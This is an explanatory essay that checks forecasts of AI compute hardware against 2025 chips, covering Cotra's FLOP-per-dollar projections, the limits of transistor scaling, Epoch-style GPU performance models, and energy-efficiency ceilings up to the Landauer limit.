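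Energy use offers a rough check on whether Cotra's ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP per dollar is possible. At 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, a dollar buys 45 million joules, so reaching the ceiling would require about 2.2 × 10¹⁶ FLOP per joule even if hardware were free. An H100 at full speed performs about 1.4 × 10¹² FLOP per joule, so energy efficiency would have to improve about 16,000-fold, or 4.2 orders of magnitude. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* estimates that chips can gain about two orders of magnitude in FLOP per joule within the current paradigm and about six if they approach the Landauer limit. On those estimates, the ceiling is physically possible, but chips resembling today's could not reach it unless electricity became far cheaper.

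Forethought's figure of two orders of magnitude is close to Cotra's factor of 144, which is about 2.2 orders of magnitude. But Forethought counts only operations per joule, while more than a third of Cotra's doublings come from savings on research, manufacturing and replacement, so Forethought's figure doesn't confirm Cotra's.

### How confident was Cotra?

Cotra was not very confident in her hardware forecast. In the passages that Hadshar collects, she called her estimates "unusually unstable" and expected that a conversation with a hardware expert could easily change her mind. She thought these were the numbers in the report "most likely to be knowably mistaken", meaning that better information already existed. The semiconductor industry regularly publishes detailed technical forecasts, and she had neither read them nor interviewed anyone who worked on them.

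Ajeya Cotra concentrated on how much computation training would require. According to *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines*, disagreement with her other estimates is therefore unsurprising.

Cotra also considered the forecast most reliable until about 2040 and much less certain after that. On her curve, FLOP per dollar rises by 1.8 orders of magnitude between 2025 and 2040 and by 4.6 between 2040 and 2100, so over 70% of the improvement, measured in orders of magnitude, comes in the less certain period.

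The model doesn't reflect these doubts, because it uses probability distributions for the amount of computation that training requires but a single halving time for the price of computation. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* quotes Marius Hobbhahn of the safety organisation Apollo Research, who objected that fixed values for variables like this one make the model overconfident, and that it should have used distributions that change over time. Users can enter a different halving time, but the published probabilities still leave out most of the uncertainty Cotra expressed about chips.

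### The 2022 revision

Two years later, in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra corrected the starting point. Her estimate for 2025 rose from 4 × 10¹⁷ to 3.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar, an increase of 9.5 times. She gave three reasons:

- **The reference chip was out of date.** She had used Nvidia's V100, which was already on its way out in 2020. The A100 came out almost immediately after the report and offered 2 to 3 times as much performance per dollar.
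- **Large companies pay less.** She had used the rental price of a V100, about $1 an hour, and large companies get compute 2 to 3 times more cheaply than that.
- **Utilisation had improved.** She had assumed one-third of peak speed, and developers were now achieving perhaps 50%, which is 1.5 times as much.

Multiplying the midpoints of the ranges gives 2.5 × 2.5 × 1.5 = 9.4, which accounts for the whole revision. Only the change of chip, a factor of 2.5, reflects better hardware. The remaining factor of 3.75 comes from a different price basis and from software that uses more of the same chips' capacity.

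None of the three reasons affects how fast chips will improve. The revision moves the whole curve up by about eight years of progress at a 2.5-year halving time. If the maximum stays at 10²⁴, the revision also reduces the gain remaining after 2025 from 6.4 orders of magnitude to 5.4.

### How did the two figures compare with chips in 2025?

A fair comparison uses each forecast's own assumptions. The 2020 figure is based on rented chips at one-third utilisation, and the 2022 figure is based on a large company's lower costs at one-half utilisation. The table applies both utilisation rates to the prices given earlier, with 16-bit arithmetic throughout and a four-year working life for purchased chips. The H100 again counts as 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, and the B200 as 2.25 times that.

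| Chip and price basis | Price | FLOP per dollar at one-third utilisation | At one-half |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100, market-wide rental index, October 2025 | $2.84 an hour | 4.2 × 10¹⁷ | 6.3 × 10¹⁷ |
| H100, one-year rental, October 2025 | $1.70 an hour | 7.1 × 10¹⁷ | 1.1 × 10¹⁸ |
| H100, purchase | $26,000 | 1.6 × 10¹⁸ | 2.4 × 10¹⁸ |
| B200, purchase | $40,000 | 2.4 × 10¹⁸ | 3.6 × 10¹⁸ |
| B200, share of a complete server | $75,000 | 1.3 × 10¹⁸ | 1.9 × 10¹⁸ |

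The 2020 forecast of 4 × 10¹⁷ was almost exactly right for an ordinary renter paying the index price, and too low by less than a factor of two for one on a one-year contract. The 2022 forecast of 3.8 × 10¹⁸ was also very close for a company that bought B200s, if only the cost of the chip is counted. Counting the whole server makes the forecast about twice too high, and including buildings and power would widen the gap. Cotra's spreadsheet measures spending in 2020 dollars, and US consumer prices rose by about a quarter between 2020 and 2025, so converting to 2020 dollars would raise every figure in the table by roughly that much.

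The two forecasts differ by a factor of 9.5, but both can be fairly accurate because they describe different buyers. The revision isn't evidence that hardware had improved nearly tenfold more than expected, and combining the 2022 figure with cloud rental prices would be a mistake.

Small changes in the assumptions can change whether the 2022 forecast looks too high or too low. An H100 bought for $30,000 in 2023 exceeded the forecast at peak speed, with 4.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar, but reached only 2.1 × 10¹⁸ at one-half utilisation. Hadshar compared the forecast with a 2023 Epoch AI estimate and judged the forecast already inaccurate, though closer than the figure from the tournament's superforecasters, who also expected slower progress up to 2050. Training at 8 bits would double every figure in the table, and the 2022 forecast would then look too low for purchased chips and about right for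 complete servers.

The report's forecast rate of improvement has also been reasonably accurate. A halving time of 2.5 years means growth of 32% a year, which is close to the measured trend for 32-bit speed and slower than most estimates for 16-bit speed. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 retrospective, also finds that Cotra's forecast for FLOP per dollar was close. It attributes most of the report's error to algorithmic progress, which she estimated at about 30% a year but which turned out to be around 200%.

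## How small can transistors get, and when would that stop the growth of chip performance?

Cotra's ceiling on FLOP per dollar was a judgement that wasn't based on any particular device. Marius Hobbhahn and Tamay Besiroglu instead tried to calculate a limit from transistor size. In Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance* (2022), they estimated that GPUs would stop getting faster sometime between 2027 and 2035. The physical obstacles behind that estimate are real, but the dates depend heavily on treating the names of manufacturing processes as if they were sizes.

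### What goes wrong when a transistor shrinks

A transistor switches a current that flows between two terminals, the source and the drain, through a strip of silicon called the channel. A thin insulating layer separates the channel from a third terminal, the gate, which controls the current.

If the insulating layer gets too thin, electrons pass through it. This quantum effect, called tunnelling, grows roughly exponentially as the layer thins. A paper from 2000 that Hobbhahn and Besiroglu cite put the thinnest practical oxide layer at 1.3 nm, including 0.6 nm to allow for rough surfaces. Manufacturers have since turned to hafnium oxide, which does the same job in a thicker layer.

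Shortening the channel causes a different leak, described in *The Si-based logic scaling roadmap* by imec, a Belgian research centre that works with most of the large chipmakers. When the source and drain are close together, they influence the channel too, and current flows even when the gate is off. A thinner channel helps, up to a point, because every part of it is then close to the gate. Intel has made experimental silicon transistors that perform well with gates just 6 nm long. In these devices, according to Semiconductor Digest, thinning the channel below 4 nm barely improved the gate's control. The trade journalist Dave Lammers reports that below 3 nm, electrons scattered off the channel's surfaces and moved less easily.

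Heat also limits how short a transistor's gate can be. An article in the magazine Asterisk cites a 2015 estimate that gates shorter than 4–5 nm would not work, because random thermal motion would switch the transistors on and off. The estimate depends on the material, but for silicon it is not far below the length of gates Intel has already built.

Transistors this small are also hard to make alike. The pattern of atoms in a silicon crystal repeats about every half a nanometre, so a 3 nm channel is about six repeats thick, and adding or removing one repeat changes its thickness by about a sixth. A laboratory can pick out its best device, but an H100 needs 80 billion transistors that all switch at nearly the same voltage.

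This affects memory more than logic. Processors keep data they need immediately in SRAM, which usually stores each bit in six closely matched transistors. SemiWiki says SRAM cells have "virtually stopped" shrinking in the most advanced processes. If memory takes up 40% of a chip's area and only the logic doubles in density, the chip shrinks by 30% instead of 50%.

### New structures

Manufacturers have responded by changing the transistor's shape. From around the 14 nm generation, they turned the channel on its side to form a fin and wrapped the gate around three sides of it. They are now moving to gate-all-around transistors, in which the channel is a stack of thin horizontal sheets and the gate surrounds each sheet. In *The near-term logic technology roadmap*, imec expects this structure to last at least three generations.

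The next step is to stack transistors. CMOS logic pairs n-type and p-type transistors, which respond to the gate voltage in opposite ways. Today the two sit side by side, but a complementary FET (CFET) puts one on top of the other. The newsletter Always Be Curious, in *Decoding imec's new industry roadmap for Logic innovation* (2026), reports that Intel's CFET experiments shrank logic circuits by 30–50%, and SemiWiki expected CFETs to cut the area of SRAM cells nearly in half.

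CFETs are still far from mass production. In September 2026, imec's *CFET technology moving forward, backed by integration efforts and DTCO studies* described a new way of connecting the lower transistors from the back of the wafer, which raised the share that worked from 45% to 85%. A commercial chip needs almost all of its transistors to work. TrendForce cites a report that TSMC, the Taiwanese company that made 90% of the world's advanced chips in 2024 by Stanford University's count, has demonstrated a CFET circuit with about 1,000 transistors. SemiWiki had expected CFETs in around 2029, but imec now considers them most likely from 2033. Even then, imec thinks some chipmakers may instead keep developing gate-all-around transistors or build a chip from layers made with different processes.

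Power delivery is changing sooner. Chips have traditionally received power from the front, through the same stack of wiring that carries signals, and the current may cross 15 or more layers of metal. Delivering power from the back of the wafer wastes less of it and leaves more room at the front for signal wires, so designers can pack transistors more tightly. A16 will be TSMC's first process with this feature, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *TSMC Tech Symposium 2026 By The Numbers* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *TSMC unveils process technology roadmap through 2029* (2026) reports that A16 has been delayed to 2027.

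### How much denser will chips get?

The "A" in these names stands for ångström, a tenth of a nanometre, so A14 is nominally a 1.4 nm process. imec's 2026 roadmap gives two real dimensions for each generation, gate pitch and cell height. Gate pitch is the distance between the centres of neighbouring gates, and cell height is the height of the standard blocks from which designers assemble logic. Their product is a footprint that the industry uses as a rough guide to logic density. The dimensions in this table come from Tom's Hardware's *Imec's 2026 roadmap details 0.3nm nodes by 2038*.

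| Generation | Year | Gate pitch | Cell height | Footprint | Density compared with N2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| N2 | 2026 | 48 nm | 132 nm | 6,336 nm² | 1.0 |
| A14 | 2028 | 45 nm | 115 nm | 5,175 nm² | 1.2 |
| A10 | 2030–31 | 42 nm | 98 nm | 4,116 nm² | 1.5 |
| A7 | 2033 | 42 nm | 80 nm | 3,360 nm² | 1.9 |
| A5 | 2035–36 | 42 nm | 64 nm | 2,688 nm² | 2.4 |
| A3 | 2038 | 39 nm | 50 nm | 1,950 nm² | 3.2 |

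Density rises 3.2-fold in twelve years, doubling about every seven years instead of every two. Most of the gain comes from shorter cells, and gate pitch falls by only a fifth over the period. If the node names were real lengths, going from 2 nm to 0.3 nm would make chips 44 times as dense.

TSMC's plans match the early part of this table. TSMC expects A14 to enter production in 2028 with over 20% more logic density than N2, and either 15% more speed at the same power or 30% less power at the same speed. TSMC (2026) plans to follow A14 in 2029 with A13, which takes up 6% less area.

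The later rows are more speculative. They depend on CFETs working at scale, and A3 may also require a generation of lithography machines (which print circuit patterns with light) beyond the newest ones. TSMC doesn't plan to use even the newest ones before 2030. Beyond A3, silicon channels would have to be so thin that they would carry too little current. imec proposes replacing silicon with a family of materials that form layers 0.7 nm thick, but nobody has found one that suits both n-type and p-type transistors.

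A 3.2-fold gain is close to the factor of 3 that Cotra expected from better transistors over 20 years, but hers was a gain in computation per dollar, and a square millimetre of silicon costs more with each new process.

Between 2015 and 2022, industry roadmaps pushed back the predicted end of transistor shrinking by seven years. The 2015 edition of the main roadmap expected further shrinking to become uneconomic by 2021, according to Physics Today's *Transistors may stop shrinking in five years* (2016). The first edition of its successor, the International Roadmap for Devices and Systems, expected shrinking to level off around 2024 (IRDS (2016)), and the 2022 edition expected this around 2028.

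These predictions were better than that suggests. The 2015 roadmap also forecast that manufacturers would keep raising density by building upwards. Design & Reuse's *Roadmap Says CMOS Ends ~2024* describes a forecast that gates would soon be too close together to leave room for the electrical contacts between them. Gate pitch has indeed almost stopped falling. TSMC's N3 process, in production since 2023, already had a pitch of 45 nm, which is also imec's figure for A14 in 2028.

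### Hobbhahn and Besiroglu's model

Hobbhahn and Besiroglu started with 1,948 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021 and 21 features that might explain their speed. They dropped any feature that correlated weakly with speed, changed irregularly over time, or had no clear causal effect, which left six. They then compared combinations of the six with a statistical score that penalises complexity, and chose a model with two: the number of cores (the small units that do arithmetic in parallel) and process size. For speed, they used peak 32-bit FLOP/s without tensor cores. The fitted relation is

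**log₁₀(FLOP/s) = 10.07 + 0.919 × log₁₀(cores) − 0.397 × log₁₀(process size in nm)**

Doubling the number of cores raises speed by 89%. Halving process size raises it by 32% if the number of cores stays the same. Together, the number of cores and process size account for 95% of the variation in log speed, but the number of cores alone accounts for 94%. Transistor size therefore matters mainly because it limits how many cores fit on a chip.

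The H100 was released after the period covered by the data, so it provides a small test of the relation. For a chip with 16,896 cores and a nominal process size of 4 nm, the relation predicts 5.2 × 10¹³ FLOP/s, about 22% below the H100's actual 6.7 × 10¹³ FLOP/s.

To project speed forwards, Hobbhahn and Besiroglu extended the trends in both features. Across all GPUs, the number of cores had doubled every 2.7 years and process size had halved every 4.8 years. They then added two limits:

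- **Process size.** They drew the smallest possible size from a distribution with a median of 1.5 nm and almost all of its weight between 0.7 and 3 nm. They describe 0.7 nm as only slightly more than the width of a silicon atom, but the figure comes from a 2020 prototype with a fin made of a different material, molybdenum disulphide.
- **Transistors per core.** No GPU in the data had fewer than 600,000, and those used for machine learning had at least 2.4 million or so. The model draws the minimum from a distribution with a median of about 1.35 million.

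The projection for the fastest GPUs was run 1,000 times, with different limits each time. In every run, growth slows when transistors stop shrinking, though designers keep adding cores by using fewer transistors for each one. The median date for this is 2030. Growth stops when cores can't get any simpler, at a median date of 2033 and a speed between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. The model includes no other source of improvement, so performance stays flat after that.

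### How much depends on the assumptions?

The model's weakest assumption is that process size measures something physical. Hobbhahn and Besiroglu knew that it was a label but found that it had tracked real transistor dimensions closely in the past. On imec's roadmap, the label reaches the model's 0.7 nm floor in 2033, when gates are still 42 nm apart, and falls below it two or three years later. Because the label is not a physical measurement, reaching 0.7 nm does not mean that transistors have reached an atomic limit. The projected date also depends heavily on the floor. At the historical pace, lowering it from 3 nm to 0.7 nm delays the end of shrinkage by ten years.

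One reader suggested using transistor density instead of the label, which imec's figures allow us to do roughly. An H100 has about 4.7 million transistors per core. If density rises 3.2-fold and each core needs only 1.35 million transistors, a chip of the same size can hold about 11 times as many cores. The core term in the fitted relation then gives a speed about nine times the H100's, or 6 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. This estimate is slightly low because the H100's process is older than N2. It is within Hobbhahn and Besiroglu's range, so their ceiling holds up fairly well, but their date of 2033 looks too early because the chip would arrive in 2038.

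The ceiling isn't precise, though. When Hobbhahn and Besiroglu applied the same method to the median GPU, they got a final speed of 3 × 10¹⁴ to 5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, with a median date of 2039 for reaching it. An average GPU shouldn't have a higher physical limit than the best one. They thought this result was too high because average GPUs had been catching up with the leaders, and they trusted the projection for the fastest GPUs more.

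The limit on transistors per core is based on past chips rather than on physics. Designers had less reason to simplify cores while each new process gave them more transistors, and Hobbhahn and Besiroglu accept that the number per core could fall below its past minimum. They also leave out three-dimensional chips. In a 2021 analysis that they cite, a writer called Veedrac estimated that density could still rise 20- to 100-fold, depending on how well stacking works.

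Their argument about chip area is less convincing. They say that even a chip ten times larger would be only about three times as fast, citing a rule of thumb that performance grows with the square root of area. That rule applies to making a single core bigger. A larger GPU can have more cores instead, and by their own relation, ten times as many cores would give an eightfold gain.

### Have newer chips passed the limit?

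They appear to have, but only in a kind of computation the model doesn't cover. The H100 reaches about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s when its tensor cores work on 16-bit numbers, and the B200 is 2.25 times as fast. The model includes neither tensor cores nor 16-bit numbers.

At 32 bits, the H100's 6.7 × 10¹³ FLOP/s is just below the predicted range. AMD's MI300X (2023) and Nvidia's RTX 5090 (2025) are near the bottom of the range, at 1.6 × 10¹⁴ and about 1.0 × 10¹⁴ by their manufacturers' specifications. Starting from the H100, the model's trend for the fastest GPUs, a doubling every 2.7 years, would reach about 1.9 × 10¹⁴ by late 2026. None of these chips contradicts the model, but they are a weak test of its predicted limit because GPUs might not reach that limit until 2035.

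Even a stall in 32-bit speed would be hard to interpret. The B200 runs at roughly 8 × 10¹³ FLOP/s at 32 bits, only about a fifth faster than the H100, although its 16-bit speed is more than double the H100's. AI developers mostly want low precision, so Nvidia has used its extra transistors for that. If 32-bit speeds level off around 2030, the cause could be customers' preferences rather than the size of transistors.

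The definition of a single chip is also becoming less clear. A lithography machine can expose only a limited area at a time, known as a reticle, which limits the size of a single piece of silicon, or die. Manufacturers avoid this limit by joining several dies in one package. The B200 has two, and the MI300X has eight that do arithmetic. Per die, the B200 is slower than the H100 in 32-bit arithmetic and only about 12% faster in 16-bit, so most of its advantage comes from having twice as much silicon.

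TSMC already makes packages with an area of 5.5 reticles. It plans a 14-reticle version with about ten large computing dies for 2028, and a 40-reticle system that takes up most of a wafer for 2029. Fifteen dies as fast as the H100's would together exceed 10¹⁵ FLOP/s at 32 bits without smaller transistors, but they would cost at least fifteen times as much to make as one. Speed per square millimetre of silicon and speed per dollar matter more for the price of compute than speed per package, which could keep rising long after the other two had stopped.

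### Price and energy

Hobbhahn and Besiroglu estimate that a dollar would buy 10²² to 10²³ FLOP once transistors can shrink no further, but this is a mistake. A GPU running at 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for three years performs about that many FLOP in total, so the figures are per GPU, not per dollar. At $30,000 per GPU, the correct range is 3 × 10¹⁷ to 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar. The published figure makes it look as if computation could get close to Cotra's ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP per dollar by the time transistors stop shrinking. The top of the corrected range only matches what an H100 at the same price already delivers over three years at 16-bit precision.

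In replies to readers, Hobbhahn and Besiroglu said they had wanted to forecast speed per dollar but found price changes too hard to estimate. They also said they had looked for a consensus on whether heat would be a barrier and had not found one. Tom's Hardware reports that imec expects stacking to make heat a bigger problem, so the forecast's omission of heat probably matters more for the chips of the 2030s than for those in its data.

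Hobbhahn and Besiroglu also left out the Landauer limit, saying that most estimates of it led to much the same predictions as the limit on size. That is hard to reconcile with Forethought's estimate that energy efficiency can improve by about six orders of magnitude before chips approach the Landauer limit, because the top of Hobbhahn and Besiroglu's range is only 15 times the H100's speed.

Their replies were more cautious than the headline result. They expected manufacturers to modify or replace this type of GPU once transistors stopped shrinking, so progress would slow a little over the following decade but not stop. Readers had also told them about ideas for improving chips that might delay the limits. Even so, the work had made one of them more pessimistic, and Cotra's forecast that the price would halve every 2.5 years now seemed too optimistic for the long run.

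## How much less energy can a computation use?

Hobbhahn and Besiroglu left heat out of their forecast, but heat already limits how fast a chip can run. A chip turns all the electricity it draws into heat, so its speed depends on how much heat the cooling system can remove and how many operations the chip gets from each joule (the energy of one watt for one second):

**FLOP/s = watts × FLOP per joule**

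At 16 bits, the H100 draws 700 watts and performs 1.4 × 10¹² operations per joule, which gives about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. A faster chip must draw more power or use less energy per operation, and Nvidia has done both. *H100 vs GB200 NVL72 Training Benchmarks* (Patel and Nishball, 2025) puts the GB200 at 1,200 watts per chip.

Cooling and supporting equipment use power too. *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026) says that less than half of an AI data centre's power goes to the chips. Epoch AI estimates that at its peak, a GB200 facility draws 2.44 times as much power as its GPUs alone.

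Electricity is still a small part of the price of a FLOP. Epoch AI models a typical American data centre with 1 GW of GB200 servers, which costs $8.5 billion a year to own and run. Epoch assumes that electricity costs 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour, that the equipment averages 71% of full power, and that cooling and other overheads add 14%. On these assumptions, the data centre uses 7.1 billion kilowatt-hours a year, which cost about $590 million, or 7% of the total.

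If everything except electricity were free, a dollar would buy only 14 times as much computation as it does now. According to Ostrovsky's figures, the inflation-adjusted price of electricity in the US has stayed roughly flat since the early 2000s, so a larger gain would probably have to come from chips that do more computation per joule.

### The energy of one switch

The gate of a transistor and the channel beneath it form a capacitor, a pair of conductors that store electric charge on either side of an insulator. Its capacitance C is the charge it stores per volt, so switching the gate to a voltage V requires a charge of CV.

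As the charge builds up, the voltage across the capacitor rises steadily from zero to V. The average is V/2, so the stored energy is CV × V/2 = ½CV². But the power supply delivers all the charge at the full voltage V, which takes CV² of energy. The other half becomes heat in the wires and transistors. When the gate switches back, the stored half becomes heat as well. Each switch therefore turns ½CV² into heat, and a full cycle turns CV² into heat.

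Smaller transistors use less energy each time they switch because they have less capacitance. Lowering the voltage helps more, because the energy is proportional to the square of the voltage. Chips now run at about 0.7 volts, and running them at 0.35 volts would cut the energy to a quarter.

Voltage has stopped falling because electrons have thermal energy. The gate turns a transistor off by raising an energy barrier between the source and the drain, but some electrons always have enough energy to get over it. At room temperature, raising the barrier by 60 millivolts reduces this leakage tenfold at best. A transistor that switches over a small voltage range therefore either leaks a lot when off or carries little current when on. This limit applies only to conventional transistors. Bits&Chips' *Nanowire transistor escapes the Boltzmann tyranny* describes an experimental device that does better.

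Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, compare several estimates of the lowest usable voltage:

- **0.036 volts** is the theoretical minimum, but the current would change by a factor of only four between on and off.
- **0.2 volts** minimises the energy per operation in circuits such as multipliers. At lower voltages, they run so slowly that the extra leakage during each operation outweighs the saving.
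- **0.5 volts** is one estimate of the practical minimum. It allows 0.2 volts to keep leakage low and 0.3 volts to carry enough current.

Compared with 0.7 volts, running at 0.5 volts would halve the switching energy, and running at 0.2 volts would cut it twelvefold.

### Moving data costs more than arithmetic

Wires also have capacitance, so a chip must charge a wire to send a bit along it. The figures below, in femtojoules (fJ, 10⁻¹⁵ joules), are rough values for recent chips. Ho and colleagues collected the figures from earlier work.

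| Operation | Energy |
|---|---|
| Switching one logic gate | 0.1–100 fJ |
| One 16-bit FLOP | about 150 fJ |
| Sending one bit across a chip | 600 fJ |
| Sending one bit to another chip | 1,000–10,000 fJ |
| Reading one bit from main memory | about 5,000 fJ |

At full speed, an H100 uses about 700 fJ per 16-bit FLOP, so arithmetic accounts for only about a fifth of its energy use.

Smaller transistors have not solved this problem. A centimetre of on-chip wire has a capacitance of about 2 picofarads, and that value didn't change in industry roadmaps between 2007 and 2022. Thinner wires have less surface to hold charge, but they sit closer together, which largely cancels the benefit. At 0.7 volts, ½CV² for one millimetre of wire is about 50 fJ, so sending a bit three millimetres takes about 150 fJ, as much energy as a 16-bit FLOP.

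Engineers could surround the wires with a better insulator, but the gain can't be much more than fourfold even if the insulator is empty space, and the best insulating materials are often too brittle to survive manufacturing. Thinner wires at the same spacing would slow the signals, because resistance rises faster than capacitance falls. Wider spacing would make the chip larger and the wires longer. The most promising approach is therefore to shorten the wires by making transistors smaller or keeping data close to the circuits that use it.

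### Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu's model

Ho and colleagues estimated how many 4-bit operations a joule could pay for on a CMOS chip designed purely for energy efficiency. They added the energy of the transistors to that of the wires:

**energy per FLOP = Q × N + c × L × W × V²**

Q is the energy per transistor switch and N the number of switches per FLOP. For the wires, c is the capacitance per unit length, L the average length, W the number of wires charged and V the voltage. The model uses CV² rather than ½CV² because each wire must also discharge.

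| Input | Range | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Energy per switch (Q) | 3 × 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻¹⁸ joules | Earlier estimates for reliable switches |
| Switches per FLOP (N) | 30–3,000 | Transistors in a 4-bit multiplier, plus overheads |
| Capacitance per centimetre (c) | 0.2–2 picofarads | Today's value, and a tenfold reduction |
| Average wire length (L) | 12.5–190 nm | Five times a gate pitch of 2.5–38 nm |
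| Wires charged per FLOP (W) | 30–3,000 | One for each transistor switched |
| Voltage (V) | 0.1–0.6 volts | Low-voltage experiments and an industry roadmap |

The number of switches is based on a circuit that multiplies two 4-bit numbers with about 300 transistors. A tenth of the transistors on a chip typically switch in each clock cycle, which gives the minimum of 30. The maximum of 3,000 assumes ten times as many transistors, to allow for control circuits, and that all of them switch. A tenfold overhead seems realistic because the H100 has about 148,000 transistors for each 16-bit operation it completes per cycle. Even if only a third of these serve 16-bit arithmetic, that third is still about ten times the roughly 4,800 transistors that a 16-bit multiplier alone would need.

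The upper end of the wire length range fits imec's roadmap, which projects a gate pitch of 39 nm in 2038. The lower end requires gates about fifteen times closer together.

Ho and colleagues left leakage out of the final model. An H100's 80 billion transistors would waste 520 watts if they leaked as much as older flat transistors, but fin-shaped transistors cut that to about a hundredth of a watt. The omission matters most at the lowest voltages, where leakage is hardest to control.

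To combine the ranges, Ho and colleagues drew values at random many times and calculated the energy for each set. The draws were log-uniform, so intervals spanning equal ratios were equally likely. A voltage between 0.1 and 0.2, for example, was as likely as one between 0.2 and 0.4. Some inputs may depend on one another, since a design with shorter wires might need a different voltage. The researchers didn't know the strength or direction of these links, so they varied both at random, which widened the spread of the results.

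The geometric mean of the results was 4.7 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per joule at 4 bits, with a standard deviation of 0.7 orders of magnitude (a factor of five either way). Setting every input to the middle of its range on a logarithmic scale gives about 9 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per joule, with the energy split almost evenly between transistors and wires. The sampled result is lower because a high sampled energy for either one is enough to make the whole operation use a lot of energy.

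The well-known factor of 200 comes from comparing this result with the H100 at 16 bits. Ho and colleagues assumed that the minimum energy grows with the square of the number of bits, because simple multiplication combines every bit of one number with every bit of the other. A 16-bit operation then needs 16 times as much energy as a 4-bit one, so the limit falls to 2.9 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per joule, which is 207 times the H100's 1.4 × 10¹². Ho and colleagues give a 50% chance that improvement will stop before this point, and their summary gives a range of 50 to 1,000 times.

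The conversion between precisions makes a large difference. The H100 is only twice as fast at 8 bits as at 16, but the squared rule makes the limit four times higher, so the room for improvement doubles to about 415-fold. The squared rule is more plausible for arithmetic than for wires, because a number with twice as many bits needs only about twice as many wires.

The model is more clearly optimistic about memory, because it includes only short wires like those inside the arithmetic circuits. At the estimated limit, a 4-bit operation would use about 0.2 fJ, while reading one bit from main memory now takes about 5,000 fJ. Unless memory improved as well, a chip would have to perform more than 20,000 operations for every bit it read to keep memory from using more energy than arithmetic.

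### How long would a 200-fold improvement take?

The energy efficiency of leading AI chips has improved by about 40% a year, doubling every two years (Rahman 2024, *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year*). At that rate, a 200-fold improvement takes ln 200 ÷ ln 1.4 ≈ 16 years. Starting from the H100, released in 2022, chips would reach the limit in about 2038. The range of 50 to 1,000 times gives dates from about 2034 to 2043.

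Other figures suggest slower progress. Epoch AI repeats the 40% figure in its 2026 overview of AI chips but gives a doubling time of 2.7 years, which would mean growth of 29% a year and a date of about 2043. It also says that Nvidia's B200 does about three times as much computation per watt as the A100 did four years earlier, a gain of 32% a year. If the B200 draws 1,000 watts, it does about 1.6 times as many 16-bit operations per joule as the H100, a gain of roughly 26% a year.

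NVIDIA's *Scaling Token Factory Revenue and AI Efficiency by Maximizing Performance per Watt* claims a much larger gain, with Blackwell processing up to 50 times more tokens (pieces of text) per megawatt than Hopper, the H100's generation. This figure is for one particular AI model, and lower precision and faster connections between chips both contribute to it, so it can't be compared with the 200-fold limit on FLOP per joule.

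Developers can also save energy without new chips. In Patel and Nishball's training benchmark for GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), software updates during 2024 raised utilisation on the same H100s from 34% to 54%. By the end of the year, training used an estimated 3.63 joules per token at 16 bits, including cooling and other equipment. At the usual six operations per parameter for each token, that is about 2.9 × 10¹¹ FLOP per joule, a fifth of the H100's peak figure. Better software and cooling could recover part of this fivefold gap, but that would be a one-time gain.

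So far, energy efficiency and price-performance have improved at about the same rate, which has kept electricity's share of the cost of computing fairly steady. That share will grow if energy efficiency improves more slowly than price-performance. If the number of FLOP per dollar of non-electricity spending grew by 49% a year while energy efficiency improved by 29% a year, electricity would go from 7% of the cost to about 24% in ten years.

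### The Landauer limit

A much higher ceiling comes from thermodynamics. Erasing a bit means setting it to 0 whether it was 0 or 1 before, so two possible states become one. This reduces the bit's entropy by k ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant. Total entropy can't fall, so the surroundings must absorb at least that much, as heat. At temperature T, the minimum is

**E = kT ln 2 = 1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 300 × 0.693 ≈ 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules**

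for a room temperature of 300 kelvin, or 27 °C. A joule can therefore erase at most 3.5 × 10²⁰ bits. (Ho and colleagues print the minimum as 4 × 10⁻²¹ joules, which is kT without the ln 2.) Even a gate that switches with only 0.1 fJ uses about 35,000 times this minimum. Random thermal motion would also flip bits stored with so little energy, and Ho and colleagues think that reliable storage probably needs 10 to 100 times more.

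One FLOP requires several erasures because its output contains less information than its inputs. Multiplying two 8-bit numbers turns 16 bits of input into 8 bits of output, so at least 8 bits are erased. Forethought rounds this up to 10 to allow for intermediate steps, which gives a ceiling of about 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per joule.

Ten erasures seems too few for ordinary circuits, which also discard the intermediate results inside the multiplier. By the squared rule, an 8-bit multiplier needs about 1,200 transistors. If each transistor erased a bit in every operation, the maximum would be 2.9 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per joule, about a hundredth of Forethought's figure.

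Forethought's estimate of two orders of magnitude within the present paradigm is taken from Ho and colleagues' factor of 200, so it isn't independent evidence. Forethought's estimate of about six orders of magnitude near the Landauer limit starts from 10¹³ FLOP per joule, seven times the H100's 16-bit figure. The table gives all the ceilings in 8-bit operations and compares them with the H100. The last column assumes free hardware and electricity at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour.

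| Case | FLOP per joule | Gain over the H100 | FLOP per dollar of electricity |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 2.8 × 10¹² | 1 | 1.3 × 10²⁰ |
| Ho and colleagues' central estimate | 1.2 × 10¹⁵ | 415 | 5 × 10²² |
| Landauer limit, 1,200 erasures per FLOP | 2.9 × 10¹⁷ | 100,000 | 1.3 × 10²⁵ |
| Landauer limit, 10 erasures per FLOP | 3 × 10¹⁹ | 11 million | 1.4 × 10²⁷ |

Only the Landauer limit, which sets the minimum energy for erasing a bit at kT ln 2, follows from physics alone. The National Academies' *Future Directions for Low Power Electronics* sorts limits into five levels: fundamental, material, device, circuit and system. The Landauer limit is fundamental, the insulation around wires is a material limit, and the 60-millivolt rule is a device limit. Ho and colleagues' ceiling combines these limits with engineering judgements about circuits and whole chips, such as how low the voltage can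 go and how much control circuitry a chip needs. New designs could change those judgements, but not the Landauer limit.

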